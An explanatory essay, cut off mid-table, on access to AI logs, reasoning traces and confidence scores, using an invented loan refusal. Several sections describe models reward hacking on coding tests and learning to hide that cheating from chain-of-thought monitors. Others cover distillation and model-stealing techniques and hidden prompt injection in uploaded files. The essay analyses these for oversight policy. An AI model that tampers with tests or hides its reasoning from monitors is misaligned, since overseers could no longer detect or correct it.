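# Who Should See an AI System's Logs, Reasoning Traces and Confidence Scores

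## The records an AI system leaves and who wants them

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide on loans, employers use it to sort job applications, and platforms use it to find posts to remove. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software, now do office and programming work with little supervision. All of these systems leave records as they run. An oversight signal is any such record that someone can use to check the system, and there are three main kinds. A log is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, calls to other software ("tool calls"), alerts and human interventions. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A confidence score is the system's own numerical estimate of how likely an output, label or prediction is to be right.

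Many parties have a claim on these records: the company that built the model, the organisation that uses it, the people it turns down, other people whose data appear in them, regulators, courts and outside auditors. Their claims conflict because one party often most needs to see what another most wants to keep private.

### One refused loan

Take an invented case. Dana Reyes applies for a loan through the chat window on a lender's website. Behind the window is an AI agent that runs on another company's model. The agent reads Reyes's bank statements, passes some figures to a separate scoring program and refuses the loan, and an employee of the lender confirms the refusal. The lender's log for 12 November 2026 contains these entries:

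```
10:14:03  chat          model=agent-model-4  response.id=r-8841  input_tokens=6120
10:14:06  execute_tool  tool.name=read_statements  call.id=c-17
10:14:09  execute_tool  tool.name=default_risk  call.id=c-18  result=0.62
10:14:10  monitor       alert=out_of_domain_input  field=income_source
10:14:12  decision      application=A-2093  outcome=refuse  threshold=0.60
10:31:40  human_review  reviewer=u-305  action=confirm  seconds_open=38
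```

The model's reasoning trace has four lines:

> The stated income is €2,900 a month. Statements show a €2,500 salary plus €400 from M. Reyes, probably a sister. I'll leave out the €400 because it isn't salary, which makes debt payments of €950 38% of income. The statements also show regular payments to a physiotherapy clinic, but I'll ignore these because lending policy rules out considering health. The risk score is 0.62 and the limit is 0.60, so I'll refuse and give high debt relative to income as the reason.

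The score is the 0.62, an estimated probability that Reyes would default. The lender refuses anyone above 0.60.

A reader can tell from the log which program returned the score and that the employee had the file open for 38 seconds, but only the trace gives the reason for the refusal. Counting the sister's €400 as income lowers debt payments from 38% to 33% of income, which might have brought the score under the limit. Reyes therefore has good reason to want the trace, but its first line names the sister, who was not an applicant, and its third line is about Reyes's health.

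### Where the records come from and who holds them

An event enters a log only if a programmer wrote code to put it there. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logging and describes two ways of doing this. The programmer can build recording into the agent's software or intercept messages where the agent calls a tool or another system. The methods compared also differ in whether they capture inputs and results, timings and costs, reasoning, or permissions. A long log can therefore still lack what an investigator needs. For example, the six lines above contain no permission entry, so nobody could tell from them whether the agent was allowed to read the clinic payments.

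The field names in the extract are shortened from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a public convention for how software should record its calls to AI models. The convention leaves out the instructions to the model, the user's messages and the model's replies unless the operator opts in. It gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, so the 0.62 in the third entry would be missing by default. A lender that wants the content can also store it in a separate system with its own access controls and leave only a pointer in the log.

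A draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three categories: operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The Reyes log has entries in all three. For example, the alert about an unusual income source comes from monitoring, and the last entry records a person's action. But according to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

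Different parties hold different records. The developer, the company that builds and usually hosts the model, receives the prompt with the bank statements in it and produces the reply and the trace. The operator, here the lender, holds the loan application, the scoring program's output and the reviewer's action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly has developers build the logging, including the capture of reasoning traces, while deployers (the operators) configure it and protect it from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent.

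According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents in practice write to a simple text log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

The raw reasoning trace usually stays with the developer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, says a paying customer gets either a summary written by a different model or, by default on current models, an empty field. The customer also gets an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back on the next turn, but no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for its GPT-5.5 generation, describes similar terms. Customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see, and get a summary only if they ask for one. If the lender uses a model on these terms, the four lines above exist only on the developer's machines. The lender might have a summary, but no original to compare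 it with. If the lender instead runs a downloadable model on its own hardware, the raw text passes through its own systems, and the lender can keep or delete it.

How long these records are kept varies. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default.

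EU law will set minimum record-keeping requirements for some AI systems. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 12* (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such systems to be able to record events automatically from 2 December 2027. The operator, under *Article 26* (European Commission version), and the provider, under *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya version), must each keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". With the records split between two companies, that phrase could affect which logs each company has to keep.

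### What a score of 0.62 means

The 0.62 comes from a classifier, a program trained on past loans to estimate from a borrower's figures how likely they are to default. People also use "confidence" for two other numbers, both of which come from the language model.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To get the probability of a whole answer, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt *q* and an answer of *n* tokens:

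$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

If the answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its probability is their product, 0.36. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.6. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. The remaining number is the confidence a model states in words, and someone generally has to prompt for it. If the lender does, and the agent writes that it is 90% sure of the refusal, the file now holds 0.62, 0.6 and 90%. These don't contradict each other, because 0.62 is an estimate about the borrower, 0.6 measures how likely the model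 was to produce those particular words, and 90% is more text from the model.

Token probabilities also depend on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its probability. The average score was 0.149 with the bare question in front and 0.732 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether the token score or the model's stated confidence was better calibrated. A token score is therefore of little use to a party that doesn't know how it was measured.

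A score can be used as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that among all cases scored *p*, a fraction *p* turn out as predicted. Say the lender has 400 past borrowers. It scored 300 of them at 0.20, and 60 defaulted, or 20%. It scored the other 100 at 0.50, and 70 defaulted, so the score for this group was too low by 0.20. The usual summary, expected calibration error, weights each gap by its group's share of the cases, which here gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. This small average hides a large error among the riskier borrowers, who are closest to the limit that Reyes missed by 0.02.

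Calibration is a property of groups, so even a perfectly calibrated score would not show whether Reyes would have repaid. The lender also refuses everyone who scores above 0.60, so it never learns how many of them would have defaulted and can't use its own loan records to check whether a score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of default.

Confidence scores can also be less reliable for some users than for others. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), an experiment on multiple-choice questions, language models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.561 in African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability. In English the two errors were about equal. Showing users stated confidence instead of token probability therefore makes little difference to English speakers, but gives speakers of the African languages the less accurate of two poor measures.

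Calibration doesn't settle whether a system is fair, either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups. These claims can both be true. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a default risk score of either 0.7 or 0.3, refuses those who score 0.7, and has perfectly calibrated scores. In group A, 100 people score 0.7 and 100 score 0.3, so 100 of the 200 would repay, and the lender refuses 30 of those 100. In group B, 50 people score 0.7 and 150 score 0.3, so 120 would repay, and the lender refuses 15 of them. A creditworthy person therefore has a 30% chance of refusal in group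 A and a 12.5% chance in group B. If the lender published only its calibration figures, they would be accurate but wouldn't show this difference.

Outsiders mostly can't look up calibration figures for the language model itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

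### The parties

| Party | In the Reyes case | Wants to find out | Fears from disclosure to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that hosts the model | How the model fails in real use | Rivals copying the model from its traces; liability |
| Operator | The lender | Whether the agent follows lending policy | Applicants gaming the limit; lawsuits |
| Human reviewer | Employee u-305 | Whether to overrule this refusal | An employer or court making much of the 38 seconds |
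| User | Whoever types to the agent | Whether to rely on its answers | Strangers reading the conversation |
| Affected person | Dana Reyes | Why the lender refused, and what would change the result | Other lenders learning of the refusal |
| Data subject | Dana Reyes and M. Reyes | Who holds their data, and for what | Every further copy |
| Regulator | The financial supervisor | Whether the lender breaks the law across many cases | Leaks that make firms less forthcoming |
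| Court | A judge hearing Reyes's claim | What happened in this one case | Publicity for people outside the case |
| Auditor | An outside firm | Whether the system meets stated criteria | Losing access after an unwelcome finding |

Dana Reyes appears in three of these rows, as a user who typed into the chat window, as the affected person and as a data subject. Different people can easily hold these roles. If Dana Reyes had applied on paper, the lender's clerk would have been the user. M. Reyes is only a data subject and probably doesn't know that the record exists.

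Nobody in the table has complete information. *Information Flow* (2024), part of an AI accountability report from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, explains that operators may not know whether the training data resemble their own applicants, and developers may not know how customers use the product. People on the receiving end may not even know that an AI system is involved, which makes it hard to use any legal rights they have. Vadlamani and colleagues list the access each kind of auditor typically has, and those further from the developer have less. Internal teams can inspect the model itself, while outside researchers and users can usually only send inputs and look at outputs.

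### Four questions about access

Arguments about "access to the records" tend to combine four separate decisions: who may see the records, in how much detail, what has to happen first, and what they may say afterwards. Two proposals can agree on the first and differ widely on the other three. Reyes might get one sentence from the trace, while the supervisor gets all four lines. The supervisor's right might depend on a complaint, or might cover a random sample of refusals every quarter. An auditor might read everything but have to keep it confidential, in which case Reyes gains nothing directly from the audit.

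Ezell and colleagues propose basing the level of detail shared on the severity of the incident and the sensitivity of the information, instead of applying a single rule to everyone. An incident report would include a redacted log by default. Investigators who ask would get complete logs, and a sufficiently severe incident could justify access to the model itself.

NTIA distinguishes between two ways information reaches outsiders, push and pull. Companies push information when they publish a report on a model or send Reyes a letter with the reason for the refusal. Outsiders pull it when they access the system and extract what they need, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. NTIA recommends a mix of the two, part of it compulsory. When a company pushes information, it chooses what to include, so it can accurately cite high debt relative to income in its letter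 to Reyes without mentioning the €400. To pull information, a person has to know that a record exists and ask for it before it is deleted. If the developer deletes its copy after 30 days, Reyes has until 12 December to ask.

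## What each record gives away when it is shared

The lender and the developer could give Dana Reyes the whole file with little harm. Reyes already knows about the sister's €400 and the physiotherapy clinic, one reasoning trace is no use for building a rival model, and one score reveals almost nothing about the formula behind it. Disclosure becomes harmful when somebody collects many records or when a record reaches people other than the one who asked for it, and who is harmed depends on the kind of record.

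### Traces as training material for rivals

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival sends the stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the best replies and trains its own model to give those replies a high probability. The rival's model learns from each token, so a longer reply gives it more guidance. If the reply to a loan application is just "refuse", the model learns the result but not the steps. The Reyes trace, at about a hundred tokens, shows which income to count, how to work out the debt ratio and which facts to ignore.

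The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes traces as a prime target for this reason. It also lists ways to get reasoning out of a model whose developer hides the trace. A rival can ask for step-by-step working on a hard science problem, submit a draft argument for the model to correct, or have the model grade an answer and explain the grade. Students and researchers make the same requests, so the rival is hard to spot.

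In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic then told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

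On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the claims against each company. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

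ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The two governments are partly arguing about different things, because the Commerce Ministry defended distillation in general, while the advisory, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reads it, objects to a pattern of using bulk accounts, evading regional limits and extracting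 traces.

Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but outsiders can't inspect the company's logs to check this evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims about that model in July. There is better public evidence that distillation from American models is common in China. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found distillation in mainstream industrial use. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among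 several.

Traces also seem to account for only part of the copying. MiniMax ran over 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, though the September advisory accuses it of taking traces as well. DeepSeek, whose prompts were most plainly designed to elicit reasoning, ran about 1%. One paper in the Reuters review describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, whose raw traces OpenAI hid, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Hiding traces makes copying harder, but a rival can still get a good deal from answers alone.

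Defences against distillation can also affect legitimate users. Anthropic looks for high volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability. A lender that sends thousands of loan files in the same format fits much of that description, as does an auditor who submits one application under many names to test for discrimination. The September advisory suggests that developers subtly alter their output to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. If a developer mistook the auditor for a distiller, the auditor would be testing answers that no real applicant gets. Academics could face the same problem. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described their use of distillation on the big companies' models as largely accepted, provided they aren't building a commercial competitor.

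### Pressure to make traces look good

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning traces can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. This works only while the traces reflect what the model is doing, and training can make them unreliable.

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Usually the reward depends on the result alone. Suppose a developer adds a term for how the trace looks:

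$$R = T(a) - \lambda B(c)$$

Here *T(a)* is the reward for the answer *a*, *B(c)* measures how bad the trace *c* looks, and *λ* is the weight given to *B*. Suppose a model earns 1 point on a programming task if its code passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and tampering with the tests always earns the point. Let *B* be 1 if the trace mentions tampering and 0 otherwise, with *λ* = 0.8.

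| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and mentions it in the trace | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tampers and leaves it out of the trace | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model has nothing to gain from hiding its tampering if there is no penalty. Adding the penalty makes silent tampering earn the most, and raising *λ* doesn't fix this because it only lowers the middle row.

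In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning trace. They then had a second model read the traces and lowered the first model's reward whenever the second found such a plan. This stopped some of the cheating, but the first model still cheated at a substantial rate, and the second model missed it because the traces no longer mentioned the plan.

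The case against publishing traces depends on publication leading developers to train on them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, considered whether developers should show traces so that users could report problems. They worried that developers would then be pressured to train traces to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. In the Reyes case, a lawyer might quote the line about leaving out the €400, the lender might complain, and the developer might penalise similar lines in the next round of training. The next model might still leave out a sister's €400, but with nothing in the trace to show it, which would leave future applicants and the developer's own safety staff worse off.

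This is a forecast, and Korbak and colleagues cite no case of it. They made no recommendation for or against showing traces.

Developers have trained on traces by accident, without any customer involvement. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is short for chain of thought) disclosed that graders had seen traces during some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, the degree to which a trace lets an observer detect what the model is doing, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety group Redwood Research saw an early draft and mostly agreed, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* also explains how OpenAI's analysis could have missed harm. If 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned a goal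 of seeking power, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to leave such goals out while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

According to the same review, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error in which Anthropic exposed traces from one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping traces from customers therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody trains on them, and an outsider who wants to protect traces should ask how the developer checks its graders.

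Training that affects a reasoning trace doesn't have to make it less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to keep their traces monitorable, which worked both on models whose monitorability had declined and on models where it hadn't. The paper leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. If they do survive, a developer could show traces and use training to keep them informative.

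### Why OpenAI hid the traces

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, gave several reasons for showing customers a summary instead of the raw trace. OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring traces later for signs of manipulation, and argued that it therefore had to leave them in "unaltered form" and couldn't train them to follow its policies. It didn't want users to see the unaligned text that might result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

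The safety argument is mainly against training on traces. It supports hiding them from the public only if publication would create pressure to clean them up, or if the raw text would harm readers. A summary written by another model relieves some of that pressure, since the developer can polish the summary and leave the trace alone. The commercial reason for hiding traces is to prevent copying, which would still apply even if OpenAI could prove that it never trains on them.

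Neither reason is a strong argument against letting an auditor read 500 traces under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor doesn't compete with OpenAI, 500 traces would be of little use to a rival, and complaints about embarrassing wording needn't reach the public. The auditor's findings could still embarrass the company, as any audit's could. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each factor, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have hidden the traces for safety alone.

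### Scores and copying a model

An outsider who sees a yes-or-no decision learns which side of a limit a case falls on. A score also shows how far the case is from the limit, which can be enough to work out a simple model's formula.

Suppose a lender's program uses two inputs, debt payments as a share of income and the number of missed payments, and each one multiplies the odds of default by a fixed amount. (Odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment.) A rival submits three test applications:

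| Debt payments | Missed payments | Score | Odds of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Raising debt payments by ten percentage points multiplies the odds by 2.25, and one missed payment multiplies them by 1.5. The rival can now score anyone. For an applicant with debt payments of 40% and one missed payment, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which gives a score of 0.69. If the lender had returned only decisions, with its limit of 0.60, all three applications would have passed and the rival would have learned very little. Copying a model of this kind with *n* inputs generally takes *n* + 1 well-chosen queries. Real scoring programs are often more complicated, and rounding the scores makes the calculation less exact, but a rival still needs many fewer queries with detailed scores than with decisions alone.

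Large language models leak in a similar way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several commercial models using only the access that any customer had. That layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers, so an attacker who collects enough sets of scores can work out how many internal numbers there are, and then the layer itself, up to a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine. The companies returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they also let customers add a bonus to any token's score, so the team could push each token into the top group and work out its original score.

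The attack cost under $20 for two small OpenAI models, and the team estimated it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It recovered only one layer, far from a working copy, but OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to make it harder. These restrictions can also affect people who aren't trying to copy a model, such as researchers who need token probabilities to check calibration.

### Scores and the people in the training data

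Scores can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because many models are more confident about cases they were trained on. Testing for this is called membership inference, and how much it matters depends on the training data. If a debt-advice charity trains a model on its clients' records, finding out that someone's record was used reveals that they asked for help with debt.

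Say an employer has financial details for 1,000 job applicants, 50 of whom were clients of the charity. The employer runs all 1,000 through the program and flags anyone whose score looks unusually confident. If the test flags 40% of clients (its true positive rate, TPR) and 10% of everyone else (its false positive rate, FPR), then the chance that a flagged person was a client is:

$$P(\text{client} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \times p}{\text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.05}{0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

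where *p* is the share of clients on the list, 5%. The employer gets 115 names, of which 20 are right. Now suppose the employer flags only the most extreme scores, which catches 10% of clients and 0.2% of the others. That gives about seven names, five of them right, and the probability rises to 72%. The stricter test misses 45 of the 50 clients and is still much worse for the five it finds. A privacy report that gives only average accuracy can miss this danger.

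Withholding scores offers only limited protection. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) inferred whether a record was in the training data from the model's decisions alone, by checking how much they could alter an input before the decision changed. The risk looks smaller for large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the attacks they tried barely beat random guessing in most settings, partly because these models are trained on so much text, and on most of it only once or a few times.

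The people in the data can also benefit from such tests. M. Reyes might want to know whether a lender trained a model on her bank transfers, and membership inference is one of the few ways to check without the lender's help. But a result at 17% or even 72% would be weak grounds for a complaint.

### Logs and the people in them

Taking names out of a log often doesn't make it anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, from her searches for local services and for people with her surname.

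A few ordinary facts are enough to identify an applicant. Suppose a lender has 40,000 applicants. One in 200 lives in Reyes's postcode, one in 20 earns about the same salary and one in 30 pays a physiotherapy clinic. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of applicants who match on all three by chance is 40,000 ÷ (200 × 20 × 30), or about 0.33, so a match is quite likely to be Reyes. Somebody who knows that Reyes applied at 10:14 on 12 November can find the record from the time stamp alone.

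Language models make this sort of detective work easy. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models Reddit posts and asked them to guess details such as the writer's location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

One user's log usually holds other people's data too, because people paste in emails to translate and documents to edit with the names still in them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found personally identifying information in 48% of the translation requests they examined from real ChatGPT conversations. Reyes can agree to an auditor reading the loan file, but not on behalf of M. Reyes, whose name and payments are in it. The log also records the reviewer's 38 seconds, which an employer could use to discipline employee u-305.

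Logs also contain company secrets. The lender's instructions to the agent may set out its lending policy, and the log states the 0.60 limit. In 2023 Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. An operator can remove prompts and replies before sharing a log, as OpenTelemetry's convention does by default, which protects both people and trade secrets. But in the Reyes case, an auditor would then know only when the refusal happened and could not find the missing €400. Technical methods can avoid some of this conflict, such as running an auditor's checks without handing over the raw log.

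### Will applicants game the score?

Another reason for lenders to keep scores and their inputs secret is that applicants who know them may change what the program measures without becoming more likely to repay. Some will do this, but many of the changes that disclosure encourages are ones the lender should want.

| What an applicant does after seeing the file | Does the risk of default fall? | Can the lender check? |
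|---|---|---|
| Pays off a small loan before reapplying | Yes | Yes, from credit records |
| Shows a year of transfers from a sister | No, but the estimate gets more accurate | Yes, from bank statements |
| Asks the sister to label the transfers "salary" | No | Yes, the payer isn't an employer |
| Borrows from a friend to raise the balance for a month | No | Partly, from older statements |
| Hides instructions to the AI agent in an uploaded file | No | Only if someone thinks to look |

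Paying off the loan is a real improvement, and the year of transfers corrects a mistake. The other three changes are manipulation. Reyes would learn about the "salary" trick only from the trace, where the agent explains why it left out the €400. But Reyes also needs that line to correct the mistake, so a lender that hides it to prevent the trick also leaves the mistake uncorrected.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision systems in only a narrow range of situations, even with substantial disclosure. In lending, secrecy is worthwhile only if applicants can easily change an input, the change leaves their true risk the same, and it leads the lender to a wrong decision. A long record of on-time payments doesn't meet the first condition, because applicants have to pay on time for a long period to build one.

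FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, publishes rough weights for its inputs, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. Many Americans can also see their own scores. Some people gamed the system by paying a stranger with a good record to add them to a credit card account. FICO changed its formula to reduce the benefit but kept publishing the weights, and lenders still use the scores. This is good evidence for disclosing the main inputs and their rough importance, but weaker evidence for publishing an exact formula, which FICO keeps secret.

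The objection is stronger for fraud checks and spam filters. The people they target will read any published rule closely, and a spammer can easily reword a message. An operator therefore has good reason to keep such rules from the public while they are in use. That reason doesn't extend to a regulator, a court or an auditor with a duty of confidentiality, since none of them is trying to get past the filter. The reason for secrecy also weakens with time, because nobody can game a rule that the operator has retired.

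## How much an overseer can learn at each level of access

How much a regulator or auditor should see, even under a duty of confidentiality, depends on what they could find out from each record.

### From outputs to weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This scheme predates OpenAI's o1 and doesn't include reasoning traces,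 which fit best between confidence scores and activations.

| What the overseer gets | In the Reyes case | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "Refuse" or "approve" for any test application | Comparing applicants who differ in one respect |
| Scores | The 0.62 and the agent's token probabilities | Checking calibration and how close a case is to the limit |
| Reasoning traces | The four lines about income and the clinic | Finding facts worth testing |
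| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it reads the file | Training a detector for lies |
| Weights | Full control of a copy of the model | Searching efficiently for failures; retraining to bring out hidden abilities |
| Documents | The lending policy and the scoring program's training data | Checking how the companies built the system |

Documents don't really belong at the top of this ladder, because access to them is separate from access to the model. An auditor can read the lender's policy without any access to the model, and someone who downloads an open model gets its weights but often not its training data. Logs are separate too, because they record what the system did with real applications. A query shows how the current system handles an invented application, so queries might not reproduce the refusal of Dana Reyes's loan if the developer has updated the model since 12 November.

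### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they test the ones they think of and miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter in front of it did. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

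An auditor with the weights can calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to reveal harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. But Google argued when it lobbied on the EU AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

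Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. They think outputs are better evidence than other records because an auditor can attribute them to the system with certainty. Black-box tests also cost relatively little and don't require developers to disclose trade secrets or training data. The tests still work after the developer changes the model, so a regulator can run the same test on every lender. Auditors can also run them before launch, using hypothetical applicants.

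Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test: the auditor starts from a presumption and asks how surprising the results would be if it were true. Say the law presumes that a lender treats men and women alike. An auditor submits 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and 181 pairs get the same answer for both. In the other 19, the lender refuses only the woman 15 times and only the man 4 times. If sex made no difference, each of the 19 would be a coin toss, and the chance of at least 15 going against the woman would be:

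$$\sum_{k=15}^{19} \binom{19}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{19} \approx 0.0096$$

A court that accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding against a lender would reject the presumption of no discrimination. If the law instead presumed discrimination, the lender would have to show that any difference was small, which could take many more pairs. How much evidence, and therefore access, an auditor needs depends partly on a legal choice about who has to prove what.

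The two papers' positions are compatible, although their titles sound opposed. Cen and Alur write that black-box tests can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that they may not provide enough for a legal claim. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful and want more access when an audit calls for more scrutiny. Both teams would let every auditor query the system and would give some auditors more access.

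They differ mainly on how often to grant more access. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many companies can't be tailored to each system. This argument is good when auditors are checking thousands of lenders for discrimination, but weaker for the few most advanced models, which auditors could examine individually.

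### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps. They also varied how much data and computing power the auditor has, which arguments about access tend to leave out.

The researchers simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that learn an audit task from examples with known answers. They varied how much of the target model a probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. The parameter count represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random settings.

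| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
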